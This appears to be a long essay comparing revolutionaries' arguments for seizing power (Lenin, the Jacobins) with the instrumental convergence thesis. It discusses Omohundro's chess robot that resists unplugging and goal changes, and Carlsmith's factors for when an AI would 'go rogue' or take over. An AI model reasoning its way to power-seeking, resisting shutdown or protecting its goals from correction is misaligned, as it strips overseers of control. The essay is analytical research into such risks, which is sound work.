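# Seizing power for the sake of the cause, and what it shows about instrumental convergence

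## What is being compared when a zealot is likened to a power-seeking AI?

Revolutionaries, religious rulers and coup leaders have often argued that they must govern because nobody else will bring about the ideal they serve. Vladimir Lenin made this argument in September 1917, when Russia had a weak provisional government, several quarrelling socialist parties and a Constituent Assembly that had yet to meet. In *The Bolsheviks Must Assume Power* (1917), a letter to his party's leading committees, he wrote that "a Bolshevik government alone" would satisfy the peasants and that only his party, once in power, could make sure the Assembly met. He warned that history would not forgive the Bolsheviks if they held back, and by October he was calling it a crime to wait.

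Taken at face value, Lenin's argument is that the peasants need land, the country needs peace, and a Bolshevik state is the way to get both. None of it concerns what he wanted for himself. This raises the general question of whether a goal alone can lead someone to seek power. A person with no taste for command or admiration might still try to capture a state, only because they care about something else and have concluded that a state would help.

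Some of the best-known arguments for expecting AI systems to seek power assume an agent that pursues a single goal. The nearest human equivalent seems to be the zealot, in the descriptive sense of a person who gives one ideal priority over nearly everything else. Zealots offer some evidence that the mechanism in these arguments works in practice if they come to seek power by reasoning from their ideals, but much less if they wanted power anyway.

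### Means, ends and power

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve a final goal. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to share some instrumental goals, such as survival, resources and power. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of drivers who are heading to different places but almost all stop for fuel. An observer can predict these stops without knowing any of the destinations or assuming that drivers want fuel for its own sake.

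The idea entered the study of AI largely through *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published 2008), in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system with a harmless goal can still do harm. He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI of any design would show certain "drives", or "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The paper begins with a chess-playing robot, an example he worked through in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). The robot's only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it and, if the roboticist keeps trying, to stop the roboticist permanently. It has a reason to rob banks, because money would buy chess books and tutors. It would resist a programmer who tried to make it value checkers as well, because playing checkers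 would leave less time for chess. Nobody programmed the robot to be greedy or to protect itself, but both behaviours follow from its goal of winning at chess.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the instrumental convergence thesis its name and usual wording. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he wrote that attaining several things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One of these is survival. An agent that places no final value on its own existence will usually still have a reason to survive, because it can then keep working for whatever it does value.

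Bostrom had a reservation about the word "drive" that matters a good deal for the comparison with people. The word suggests an inner tug that willpower may or may not resist. Filing tax returns is fairly convergent, since failing to file brings trouble that would interfere with almost any other plan. Most adults file, yet nobody would say they have a drive to do it. A leader who sought power purely as a means would want it roughly as other people want their taxes done. That is an odd picture of a revolutionary, though not an impossible one.

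The philosopher Christian Tarsney observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that the concept of power plays little explicit role in Omohundro's and Bostrom's papers. Later writers made it the heading for the whole list, on the grounds that survival, resources and information all increase what an agent can do. In this broad sense, power is the ability to influence which outcomes come about. In politics, the word usually means control over what others may do, which is what Lenin sought. A charity that doubles its income gains power only in the broad sense, because it takes control from no one.

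The two senses are easy to confuse, as the philosopher David Thorstad complains in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He notes that an agent that tries to put itself in a better position to achieve its goals may want to benefit humanity, save whales or drink green tea. It is unsurprising that idealists look for means to their ends, so the comparison is informative only if they seek control over other people and do so because of the ideal.

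### How strong a claim?

Thorstad also separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often conflate. The weakest, Goal Realization, is that certain things, including power, would help with most goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Bostrom moves from helpfulness to pursuit with the single word "implying", which Thorstad thinks obscures most of the difficulty.

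His example is money, which would help with many of his goals. It doesn't follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Agents have several goals at once, and a means that serves one may undermine the rest. The catastrophic claim is even harder to infer. Most people pursue some money, far fewer would take it at great cost to others, and hardly anyone tries to gain permanent control of the human race. Thorstad attributes this last fact partly to the poor odds and partly to most people finding world domination unappealing. He argues that the leading defences of the thesis, including a well-known set of mathematical theorems, do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

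The three claims are useful for examining history because each requires different evidence. Lenin's letter shows that one man believed power would serve his cause, and his party's seizure of power adds one instance of pursuit. But "a wide range of agents" is a claim about how common something is, so people who shared an ideal and declined power count as much as those who took it. The catastrophic claim is harder to test on humans because no ruler has permanently disempowered everyone. The closest thing in politics is entrenchment, which means keeping power by closing off the lawful ways others could take it. History can at least show how often idealists do this once they are in office, and whether they go further.

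Zealots are a favourable test case for the thesis. The bank example works because Thorstad cares about many things besides money. Someone who ranks one ideal above nearly everything else has fewer competing goals, and should move more easily from thinking that power would help to deciding to take it. Omohundro wrote that the chess robot would behave like "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess". Zealots fit that description only partly, because many have scruples about lying or killing, which can stop them from doing what gaining power would require even when their ideal seems to demand it. A chess robot has no such scruples unless somebody builds them in.

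### Three explanations of the same conduct

Suppose a leader says that the cause requires him to rule, and then rules. At least three explanations fit.

The leader may want power only as a means to the ideal, and would then stop wanting it after giving up either the ideal or the belief that power serves it. This explanation usually also requires the indispensability belief, the belief that only one's own faction can secure the ideal. Without it, the leader would expect the ideal to be served just as well if allies held power.

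Or the leader may have an ego motive, wanting power, status or admiration for himself, whatever he might use them for. His ideal is then either a pretext or a sincere interest that happens to favor the same actions. Bostrom concedes that such motives are common in humans. He writes that people accumulate resources far beyond their needs, and that they do much of this for status, mates, friends and influence. Altruistic or expensive non-social aims are, in his view, perhaps a less common reason. He offers no data for this, and the remark concerns wealth more than office. But it comes from the thesis's best-known proponent, and it suggests that we shouldn't assume by default that a human power-seeker is a pure case.

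The third possibility is a disposition that evolution or some other selection process produced and that the leader does not recognise in himself. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), the systems theorist Francis Heylighen argues that natural selection has given organisms internal stand-ins for selection itself. For example, an animal that knows nothing about poison spits out a bitter berry because of the taste, since earlier animals without that reaction died. Heylighen counts dominance and competition for resources among the motivations that living things have and language models lack. Extending this reasoning to politics is somewhat speculative, but if rank helped people's ancestors to leave descendants, a person may feel drawn to command and experience the pull as duty. Selection can also work within a career, if parties promote the members who push hardest and the others drop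 out.

The implications for AI depend heavily on which explanation is right. If ambition derives from a goal, it could in principle arise in any system that plans towards goals, but if it depends on an evolved appetite, it tells us little about systems with no such ancestry. Heylighen goes further and denies that instrumental convergence applies to language models at all. He argues that their goals come from users' prompts and that a realistic utility function, the formal measure of how good every possible outcome is, would be physically impossible to compute.

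The argument from computation seems weak, since Lenin concluded in 1917 that his party needed the state without computing a utility function. The source of a goal also matters little, because a goal that a user types in can require resources as much as any other. Heylighen has a stronger argument when he says that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, because those values might include the scruples that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank. But the models might also absorb ambition, since the same text contains many ambitious people.

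### Telling them apart

The three explanations predict the same speeches and much the same conduct during the zealot's rise to power, but different conduct when holding power no longer serves the ideal.

| Situation | Power derived from the goal | Ego motive | Unrecognised disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equally devoted and abler ally could rule | Steps aside, or does not mind who leads | Competes with the ally | Finds sincere reasons why the ally will not do |
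| The leader has achieved the goal | Leaves, if staying costs anything | Stays and announces a new purpose | Stays, convinced that the danger has not passed |
| Holding power now harms the goal | Gives up power | Gives up the goal | Comes to believe that the goal requires staying |

None of these tests is clear-cut, including the one involving an ally. An agent that cares only about its goal should not mind who pursues it. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AIs with the same goal, where the less capable one may decide to destroy itself so that the stronger can take control. Bostrom makes a related point about software that can copy itself, for which the survival of any particular copy need not matter much. But Omohundro noticed that even a system with many copies will usually want to preserve itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone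 else's.

The same goes for people, probably more so, since they cannot inspect each other's goals at all. Caution may explain why a leader refuses to hand over power to a stranger, but it is much harder to explain refusing a proven comrade with the same programme and a better record that way. It also matters whether the rival belongs to the leader's faction. Lenin's claim in September 1917 was on behalf of his party, so his distrust of other socialists is little evidence of whether he would have served under another Bolshevik.

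Whether a leader gives up power once the goal is achieved is a weaker test than it looks, because few goals are ever securely achieved. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to recheck the count forever, as long as it has nothing better to do. A revolutionary who stays in power to guard the revolution might be reasoning in the same way. That explanation becomes less plausible once the leader can see that staying uses up money, takes lives or damages the ideal itself. A narrow goal with a definite end, such as holding an election by a certain date, makes a far better test than "justice".

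In principle, an agent reveals most about why it wants power when power stops serving its goal. An agent that values something only as a means should drop it once it is no longer useful. Bostrom's example involves dropping cooperation rather than power. An AI that calculates decimals of pi might cooperate with people as long as cooperation yields more decimals, and turn on them once it does not. Similarly, a leader who wants power only for the sake of a cause should give up office when holding it no longer serves that cause.

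A leader who gives up half the programme to stay in office may still be doing what the programme recommends. Omohundro expects a defeated system to accept changes that save some of its original goals over destruction that saves none. It would help to know whether the leader ever tries to recover the lost half when it becomes safe to do so, and whether there was any concession he would have resigned rather than make.

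Motives can also mix, and the tests then show only which one is stronger when they conflict. Separating an ego motive from an unrecognised disposition takes a different kind of evidence, because the two lead to similar choices. Private papers help, because someone who knowingly wants power for himself has something to hide and may write differently to friends than to the public. It also helps to know when a leader came to believe he was indispensable. A belief he held for years, at some personal sacrifice and with no prospect of office, looks more like a premise than one that arrived along with the opportunity. Sincerity alone does not show whether a person's ambition follows from the ideal or merely feels that way to him, since he could keep the same diary in either case.

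## How does an ideal turn into a duty to take power and keep it?

The reasoning that leads from an ideal to a claim on power fits into five steps, although zealots seldom state all of them.

1. The ideal matters more than the other goods that pursuing it might cost.
2. Securing the ideal takes political power.
3. No other faction will secure it.
4. If the faction waits, its chance will pass.
5. So it should take power now, even if that means breaking ordinary rules against lying, killing or overturning an election.

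The first step is moral and the next three are factual. The conclusion also depends on a second moral premise, that a good enough result can outweigh the rules broken to achieve it. Someone who thinks killing for a political end is wrong whatever the result can accept all four steps and still reject the conclusion.

An action can do good without being a duty, so a duty to seize power requires a further moral idea, that anyone who fails to resist evil is responsible if it wins. The German sociologist Max Weber, in *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), found this idea in the way politicians ordinarily think, and contrasted it with the Sermon on the Mount, which tells believers not to resist evil with force. By the politicians' reasoning, a faction that could have secured the ideal but held back has done something wrong, which is roughly what Lenin told his party.

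People who share the ideal can reject the argument at any of its steps. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin rejected the first step. According to the Open University's *Two concepts of freedom*, he thought that people's goals differ too widely to be reconciled even in principle, and that belief in a final reconciliation had often led to atrocities. If Berlin was right, some people would lose things they care about even if the cause succeeded completely, and the zealot has to claim that the ideal matters more than those things too.

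The second and third steps are weakest when the aim is concrete. A movement that wants a hospital may get one by persuading whoever already governs. Karl Popper, in *Utopia and Violence* (1948), urged reformers to fight particular evils such as poverty and epidemics, partly because people agree about these far more easily than about what a perfect society is. Movements with such aims are therefore likely to find other factions willing to help. The argument for ruling alone is much stronger for distant ideals, because rivals disagree about what the ideal is.

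The fourth step poses a problem for people who believe that history's outcome is inevitable. Marx predicted that capitalism's flaws would inevitably lead to revolution and then to communism, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. If communism is coming anyway, a party that seizes power can bring it sooner but can't make it more likely. The case for seizing power then depends almost entirely on what people would suffer while waiting for communism to arrive.

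### The argument as an inequality

Suppose a faction must choose between trying to seize power and leaving it to others. Let V be the value of securing the ideal. If the faction abstains, others govern and secure the ideal with probability q_other, so abstaining is worth q_other V.

If the faction tries, it succeeds with probability p and then secures the ideal with probability q_us. With probability 1 − p it fails, others govern after all, and the faction suffers a loss F, which might include prison, exile or a crackdown on its supporters. Let C be the weight that the faction gives to the harms it does on the way. Trying is then worth

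p q_us V + (1 − p)(q_other V − F) − C.

Subtracting the value of abstaining shows that trying is the better choice when

p(q_us − q_other)V > C + (1 − p)F.

The derivation assumes that the harms in C happen whether or not the attempt succeeds. It also assumes that a failed attempt leaves the others' chance of securing the ideal unchanged, so F has to include any damage that failure does to the cause.

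In the following examples, p is 0.5, q_us is 0.6, C is 10 and F is 20, so the right side is always 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20.

| Situation | q_other | V | Left side | Right side | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others are nearly as good | 0.5 | 100 | 5 | 20 | Abstain |
| Others are hopeless | 0 | 100 | 30 | 20 | Seize power |
| Others are nearly as good, but the ideal is worth ten times as much | 0.5 | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | Seize power |
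| Others are just as good | 0.6 | any | 0 | 20 | Abstain |

The first two rows differ only in the indispensability belief, and that difference reverses the decision. With V at 100, the faction should act only if it puts its rivals' chance below 0.2. In the first row, even certain success would not be enough, because both sides would then equal 10.

The third row shows how zealots differ from everyone else. The lead that a faction needs over its rivals is (C + (1 − p)F) / pV, which is 0.4 for a moderate with V at 100 but only 0.04 for a zealot with V at 1,000. The zealot therefore needs to believe only that the other parties are slightly worse than his own, not much worse. Nobody can estimate the chances of a political programme to within four percentage points, so a small bias towards his own side could decide whether he thinks it has the lead it needs.

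A large V still isn't enough to justify the attempt, since it only multiplies the difference between q_us and q_other. If that difference is zero, no ideal is valuable enough. If the rivals are better, the left side is negative and falls further as V rises, so a zealot who thought another party abler would have a stronger reason than anyone not to interfere with it.

Thorstad distinguishes between power that would help and power that an agent would pursue. Here, power would help whenever q_us is greater than q_other, but the agent has reason to pursue it only if the left side also exceeds the downsides on the right.

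The inequality compares acting now with never acting, but the faction could also wait for a better moment. In the case where rivals are hopeless, an attempt now is worth 30 − 20 = 10 more than abstaining. If a year of organising would raise p to 0.8, an attempt next year would be worth 48 − 14 = 34. Leaving aside what people suffer during that year, waiting is better if the opportunity has more than about a 29 per cent chance of lasting. A leader who wants to act at once needs to argue that the opportunity is about to pass, as Lenin did when he called waiting a crime.

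### How much do the harms count?

No calculation can supply C. Weber thought that no ethics could settle when, or how far, a good end justifies dangerous means. He contrasted two attitudes. A person with an ethic of ultimate ends, also translated as an ethic of conviction, does what is right and leaves the results to God. A person with an ethic of responsibility answers for the results he could have foreseen.

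Weber's example of the first attitude is a syndicalist, a revolutionary trade unionist. Proof that his action will strengthen reaction and worsen the oppression of his own class will not sway him. His purpose is to keep the flame of protest alive, so the inequality is irrelevant to his decision. A pacifist with the same attitude would treat C as infinite, so no V would be large enough.

The zealot who seizes power is harder to classify, since he is absolute about the end and calculating about the means. Weber thought that people constantly slipped into this position. Those who had just preached love against violence would suddenly call for one last violent deed, after which there would be no more violence. He compared them to officers who told their soldiers before every offensive that it would be the last. Presenting a deed as the last one makes C look like a loss incurred only once, and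 makes V seem to include everything that comes afterwards.

Weber also gave an example in which C was very large and V was modest. During the First World War, in his unfriendly paraphrase, revolutionary socialists preferred some more years of war followed by revolution to immediate peace without revolution. Yet he believed that any of them with scientific training would have admitted that the revolution could not produce a socialist economy, only a bourgeois one without its feudal remnants. He remarked that even a robust socialist might reject several more years of war for that result.

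Weber's most damaging point concerns q_us. A leader who wants to impose justice by force needs an organisation, and he has to reward its members with revenge, self-righteousness, adventure, booty or office. What he achieves therefore depends more on their motives than on his own. If Weber is right, a sincere leader should estimate q_us by asking what the party's police and officials will do after it wins, rather than by examining his own intentions.

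### Ruling without wanting to

The inequality has no term for enjoying power, so its result is the same for a person who finds government tedious as for one who has always wanted office. In principle, then, an ideal and some beliefs about the world are enough to make seizing power the rational choice. But vanity may still have influenced everyone who has actually reasoned this way.

Plato described rulers of this kind in the *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC. In it, Thrasymachus thinks that rulers care for their subjects as shepherds care for sheep, for their own profit, and is certain that they hold office willingly. Socrates replies that nobody takes on other people's troubles without some kind of wage. The best people don't want money or honour, so their wage is to avoid a penalty, chiefly that of living under "someone worse" if they refuse to rule. They approach office as a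 necessary evil. Socrates adds that in a city of good men only, people would compete to avoid office as eagerly as they now compete to get it.

Plato's version predicts that good rulers will take office only when they can't hand it to people who are as good as they are or better. The inequality gives the same result when q_us equals q_other, and someone who dislikes ruling should be willing to step aside even for a slightly worse successor.

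As a reply to Thrasymachus, though, the argument has a gap. Socrates counts money, honour and escape from a penalty as wages, but leaves out the pleasure of command. If some people enjoy command for itself, that pleasure is their wage, and the fact that others ask for pay proves little about them. Plato is also describing people who consent to office. They don't need violence to get it, so C is close to zero. And the fear of living under a bad government is partly a fear for oneself, so even these rulers' motives are a little less pure than they first appear.

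Weber's classification of motives covers the possibility that Socrates left out. Weber wrote that people active in politics seek power either as a means to other aims, "ideal or egoistic", or for its own sake, for the feeling of prestige it gives. A politician who wants office for the salary is therefore using power as a means, just as an idealist is. Weber did not expect anyone's motives to be pure. He considered an instinct for power normal in a politician, and thought that the fault began when the pursuit of power stopped serving the cause and became "purely personal self-intoxication". He also thought that even a sincere person who lives for a cause lives off it too, by drawing a sense of meaning from serving it.

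He did know of people who wanted power without a cause. The American party boss of his day sought power both for money and for its own sake. But the boss rarely took office, never spoke in public and didn't mind that respectable society despised him. A person can love power without caring for admiration, so modesty is poor evidence of a pure motive.

If the leader also enjoys holding office, and E is the value he puts on that, the left side of the inequality gains pE. In the first row of the table, where the ideal contributes 5 and the costs are 20, he would then seize power if E were over 30. But a leader who doesn't enjoy office at all would make the same decision if he put his rivals' chance at 0.1 instead of 0.5, because the left side would then be 25. If liking office is what lowered his opinion of his rivals, even the leader may not know which of the two led him to seize power.

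### Carlsmith's four factors

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar comparison for AI systems in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025). He complains that people often appeal to instrumental convergence without examining all of an agent's options and motives, and says his own earlier work did this too. He compares the best plan that involves "going rogue", or seeking power in ways the system's makers did not intend, with the best plan that doesn't. The choice between them depends on four factors, each with a rough counterpart in the inequality.

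| Carlsmith's factor | What it measures | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How good the agent finds its best alternative to seeking power | q_other V |
| Ambition | How much it values the power it would gain | q_us V |
| Inhibition | How much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way | C |
| Failure aversion | How much it wants to avoid trying and failing | F |

Carlsmith's earlier essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) listed the chance of success, p, as a fifth factor. The later essay includes it in what the agent believes about its options.

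He gives the example of an employee who is thinking of hacking her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with 10 million dollars, but she would have to live abroad under a false name. Her satisfaction depends on how much she likes her job and salary, and her ambition depends on how much she wants to be a fugitive with 10 million dollars. Her inhibition is her reluctance to lie and steal, and her failure aversion is mostly fear that the police will catch her.

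Satisfaction is broader than q_other V, because it includes everything the agent likes about the alternative. In the 2024 essay, Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make one paperclip and also to spend the week with his family. Taking over the world would let him keep checking the paperclip, but it would take a month of hacking and building away from home, so he stays with his family. Most idealists also have children, jobs and friends in other parties, which give them reasons not to attempt a coup. A zealot cares about little besides the cause, so his satisfaction is close to q_other V.

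Carlsmith also separates the "pay-out", the power an agent ends up with, from the "path" to it. You might gladly accept a flourishing kingdom as a gift, but not want to rule it if you had to destroy it with nuclear weapons first. A revolutionary who needs a civil war to win has this problem. The war adds to C, and it may lower q_us, because a ruined country is a bad place to build an ideal society. Weber similarly warned that a war of beliefs, fought without regard for consequences, could discredit its goals for generations.

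Some human motives fit none of the four factors well. Carlsmith mentions a person who rejects an option because choosing it would be greedy, even though no single part of the plan repels him. A revolutionary might likewise refuse to seize power because he doesn't want to be a tyrant. The factors also apply only to an agent that makes plans, cares about outcomes over a long enough period to gain and use power, and thinks of seizing it, and many idealists have probably never considered a coup.

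Carlsmith sets aside AI systems that come to value power for its own sake, for example because training kept rewarding them for gaining it. He thinks this could really happen, but including such systems would make the argument depend on how particular motives form rather than on what a wide range of goals have in common.

Carlsmith argues that the comparison is simpler in the classic case for AI takeover, where the system is so capable that it could take over the world easily and in many different ways. F is irrelevant because success is nearly certain, and with so many paths available, the system can probably find one that violates none of its inhibitions. The inequality then reduces to (q_us − q_other)V > 0, so any advantage at all is a sufficient reason to take over. Without that assumption of easy takeover, he considers it much less clear that seeking power would be rational. Revolutionaries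 in opposition almost never have such an easy path, though a ruler who already commands the army and the police comes closer to it.

### Why stay?

Once the faction governs, it must choose whether to stay in power or hand it over. The same inequality applies, where q_other is now the chance that its successors would secure the ideal, p is the chance that it holds on to power, and C is the harm it does by staying, for example by cancelling an election.

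Suppose a faction puts its own chance at 0.6 and its rivals' at 0.4, with V, C and F at 100, 10 and 20 as before. In opposition, with p at 0.5, the two sides are 10 and 20, so it should not attempt a coup. In office, where it controls the police, p might be 0.9, which makes the two sides 18 and 12. The faction now has reason to stay in office, although its ideal and its opinion of its rivals have not changed.

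Staying in power can also make a ruler's belief that he is indispensable come true. If he bans other parties, he prevents anyone else from learning to govern, and the people he has imprisoned will want to undo his work. After a few years, his own actions may have left nobody who could safely take over.

Popper thought that a certain kind of idealism leads logically to such measures. His Utopian first chooses an ideal state and then treats all politics as a means to it. Since there is no scientific way to choose between ultimate aims, rival Utopians can't settle their differences by argument alone, and each has to win the others over or crush them. Reaching the ideal also takes a long time, and people are likely to change their minds along the way. If the aim changes, the steps already taken may have led in the wrong direction, so the Utopian must suppress criticism to keep the aim constant.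 Omohundro's chess robot protects its goal from change for much the same reason.

Popper counts propaganda as a form of violence, so his conclusion is less sweeping than it sounds. A Utopian might try to protect the aim through schools and a constitution, without a secret police. The argument still explains why someone with no love of power might fear open debate about his goals.

Thomas Hobbes gave a reason for seeking more power that requires no ideal. In *Of the Difference of Manners*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he attributed to all mankind a restless desire for "power after power, that ceaseth only in death". Even people who would be content with a moderate share may seek more, he wrote, because they can't otherwise be sure of keeping what they have. His example is kings, who have the greatest power and still work to secure it with laws at home and wars abroad. For an idealist in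 office, more power raises p, and some threat always remains that a little more power would remove.

Hobbes had an early idea similar to instrumental convergence. He thought that people with very different passions would all want to secure the means to satisfy their future desires. But he also thought that once kings feel safe, they develop a new desire, for fame, pleasure or flattery. And he observed that people with a high opinion of their own wisdom in government tend to be ambitious, because without public office they lose the honour that wisdom would bring them. Someone who believes they are the best person to govern may therefore also be motivated by ego.

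The inequality allows for reasons to leave, such as having an equally good successor or finishing the work. Once the work is finished, the left side falls to zero, and any drawback of staying is reason enough to go. But work toward ideals such as justice or equality is never finished. In a passage that Philosophy Break quotes, Berlin wrote that children obtain what their parents longed for and then face new problems that the old solutions created, "and so on, for ever". As long as something remains to be secured, V stays on the left side, and the ideal doesn't specify when to leave.

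The harm from staying could still outweigh the ideal, but a ruler can easily undercount it. In the example above, each year in office does 10 in harm. If the ruler treats every crackdown as the last, as Weber's officers treated every offensive, he compares 10 with the whole value of the ideal every time and keeps staying. If he expects ten such years, C is 100, the sides are 18 and 102, and by his own standards he should leave at once.

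A zealot with V at 1,000 doesn't make this mistake. Even with all ten years of harm included, the left side is 180 and the right side is 102, so he should stay in power. His answer would change if his party deteriorated. Weber expected a crusader's followers to turn quite easily into ordinary spoilsmen after victory. If that lowered q_us from 0.6 to 0.45, the left side would fall to 45 and the zealot should leave. To notice the change, he would need honest reports about his officials, and a government that punishes criticism receives few of them.

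## Where have movements argued this way, and what did they do?

If instrumental convergence holds for people, movements with very different ideals should use the same means. The Jacobins of revolutionary France wanted a republic of virtuous citizens, the Bolsheviks wanted a society without classes, and Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini wanted Iran to live under God's law. All of them came to argue that achieving their ideal depended on their own control of the state, and they left texts that show how they reasoned.

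### Jacobin France

In the summer of 1793 the Jacobins, the radicals who dominated France's revolutionary parliament, the National Convention, had a new democratic constitution that they never put into force. The Convention inaugurated it at a festival in Paris on 10 August. Envoys of local assemblies came from every department, according to the official record, the Convention's *Procès-verbal des monumens, de la marche et des discours de la fête*.

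France was at war with most of its neighbours and faced revolts at home. On 10 October the Convention declared the government "revolutionary until the peace", in a decree reprinted in Alpha History's *The National Convention creates emergency government*. The decree put ministers, generals and public authorities under the surveillance of the Committee of Public Safety, a small group of deputies who had to report to the Convention every week. Officials who missed a deadline for carrying out an order would be guilty of an attack on liberty. Rebellious cities would get garrisons, paid for by their wealthier inhabitants.

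As a response to invasion this was fairly restrained. The Convention still appointed the generals, and peace was a condition that anybody could check.

Louis de Saint-Just, the Committee member who presented the decree, had warned against this kind of power that spring. In a speech on the constitution, which appears in *Les plus beaux discours de Saint-Just*, he argued that governments enslave their peoples by turning on them the force they built up against foreign enemies, and he wanted to keep the two kinds of power apart. He expected any authority that both deliberates and executes to slip out of everyone else's control. He also foresaw a tyrant who would arm himself with the people's own rights, so that nobody could resist without seeming a criminal. By October he was asking the Convention to trust a committee that deliberated and executed, and that would act against enemies at home as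 well as abroad. He presumably thought losing the war would be worse.

Maximilien Robespierre gave the fullest defence of this government in *On the Moral and Political Principles of Domestic Policy*, a speech of February 1794. He told the Convention that the revolution's aim was the peaceful enjoyment of liberty and equality, in a country where people put the public interest before their own. He argued that such a government would rely on virtue in peacetime but also needed terror during a revolution, and by terror he meant "justice, prompt, severe, inflexible".

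Robespierre trusted nobody else with the task because he thought the republic's enemies had split into two factions. The moderates urged weakness and the "ultra-revolutionaries" urged excess, but he believed both were working for the return of tyranny. He said such enemies made speeches when the country needed action, rushed to act when it needed to deliberate, opposed useful changes in quiet times and wanted to reform everything in stormy ones. A critic could hardly pass this test, because disagreement in either direction counted against him. Robespierre accepted that some men went too far out of honest zeal. He advised asking suspects for "real services" instead of oaths, which left the government to decide what counted as a service.

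In terms of the inequality, he had set q_other to zero for all his rivals. His evidence for q_us was weaker. When he asked what would control the people's representatives, who stood above every other official, he could suggest only their own virtue.

He also appealed to survival. In *On the Principles of Political Morality*, an English version of the speech from 1794, he calls self-preservation "the first law of nature" and warns that no patriot would outlive a single day of restored tyranny. Omohundro's chess robot resists being unplugged for a similar reason. But the patriots' own lives were also at stake, and fear alone would have led them to the same conclusion.

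Terror openly conflicted with liberty, and Robespierre dealt with the conflict by narrowing the group to whom liberty applied. He said that the only citizens in the republic were the republicans, and that royalists and conspirators were strangers or enemies with no claim to its protection. Under this definition, the government could use terror against them without breaking its promises to citizens. He also complained that the courts were handling conspiracies like private lawsuits.

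The condition for ending emergency rule also shifted. In December 1793 Robespierre described revolutionary government as a provisional form of war that would give way to constitutional government once liberty was secure, according to the summary of his report in *Robespierre delivers an important report on the principles of revolutionary government*, from CHNM, an American university's history centre. By February the government had put down most of the revolts and the threat of invasion had receded, according to the introductory note to Robespierre's *On Political Morality*, another edition of the February speech. Robespierre told the Convention that a few victories proved little, because frightened enemies had only hidden better. France was still at war, so the October condition of peace remained unmet. But the absence of secret enemies, unlike peace, can never be confirmed.

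In March and April 1794 the government executed leaders of both factions. In July the Convention turned on Robespierre and Saint-Just and sent them to the guillotine. The surviving deputies adopted a less democratic constitution in 1795, while the war continued, which suggests that the war alone had not made constitutional government impossible.

Some who shared the ideal blamed the emergency government itself. Jean Varlet had sat on the committee behind the rising of May and June 1793, which drove the Jacobins' main rivals out of the Convention. In *The Explosion* (The Anarchist Library), he writes that some of his colleagues had risen "to establish a republican constitution", while others saw their rivals' fall as an opening for their own ambition. Someone with either motive could have given Robespierre's speech.

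### The Bolsheviks and the Constituent Assembly

In September 1917, Lenin urged the Bolsheviks to take power. They had won majorities in the Petrograd and Moscow soviets, the elected councils of workers and soldiers, and he judged that the "active majority of revolutionary elements" in the two cities was large enough to win over the people, smash its opponents and keep power.

In *Can the Bolsheviks Retain State Power?* (1917), Lenin wrote that everyone from the liberals to the near-Bolsheviks agreed the Bolsheviks would never dare to govern alone, or would quickly fall if they did. He replied that 130,000 landowners had governed 150 million people by violence since the revolution of 1905, so the 240,000 members of the Bolshevik Party could surely govern those people in the interests of the poor.

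The comparison is good evidence about p, the chance of holding on to power, but poor evidence about q_us, because the landowners had ruled for their own benefit, and ruling for the benefit of others is a different skill. A British socialist who reviewed the pamphlet five years later, in *Russia 1917*, made a similar distinction, granting that Lenin had been right about keeping power but arguing that the text of the Soviet constitution had refuted his claim that soviets were a superior political system.

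The election to the Constituent Assembly in November 1917, a few weeks after the Bolsheviks had seized the capital, tested the party's commitment to elections. Returns from some districts are missing, so counts vary, but the Socialist Revolutionaries, a party based among the peasants, won roughly 40 per cent of the vote. The Bolsheviks won a little under a quarter, the liberal Kadets about 5 per cent and the Mensheviks, the Bolsheviks' Marxist rivals, about 3 per cent. Parties of national minorities took much of the rest. The Bolsheviks did far better in Petrograd and Moscow, with nearly half the vote in each. Lenin had been right about the two cities, but the party did not yet have the same support in the rest of the country.

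He responded in December with his *Theses on the Constituent Assembly*. He argued that the parties had drawn up their candidate lists before the Socialist Revolutionaries split, so peasants who supported the party's left wing, which was now joining the Bolsheviks in government, often could not vote for it separately. He also argued that the vote came too early for most people to have grasped what the October revolution meant, that a republic of soviets was a higher form of democracy than a parliamentary one, and that counter-revolutionaries had adopted the Assembly as their slogan. He concluded that the interests of the revolution stood above the Assembly's formal rights, and that the only painless way out was for the Assembly to accept new elections and recognise soviet power without reservation.

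The complaint about the lists was fair, and new elections would have been a fair remedy. But Lenin also asked the Assembly to give up its authority in advance, so the new vote could not have removed his party from power.

Lenin had promised in September 1917 that the Assembly would meet under Bolshevik rule. It met only once, on 5 January 1918 by the Russian calendar of the time. Its majority elected a Socialist Revolutionary as chairman and declined to consider the Bolsheviks' declaration on soviet power. The Bolsheviks walked out, guards ended the session before dawn, and the soviets' executive committee then dissolved the Assembly.

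Two of the best-known objections came from Marxists who wanted socialism as much as Lenin did. In *The Dictatorship of the Proletariat* (1918), Karl Kautsky, the leading theorist of German socialism, argued that socialism was only a means of abolishing exploitation and oppression, and that socialists should abandon it if someone proved that it did not serve that purpose. Democracy was a means to the same end, and he thought socialism unthinkable without it. He also doubted that a whole class could exercise a dictatorship. Only a party can govern, he argued, so in practice the dictatorship would belong to one party and fall on other workers too. He remarked that nobody had demanded the Assembly more loudly than Lenin, and that the Bolsheviks declared the soviets superior to it only after they lost the election.

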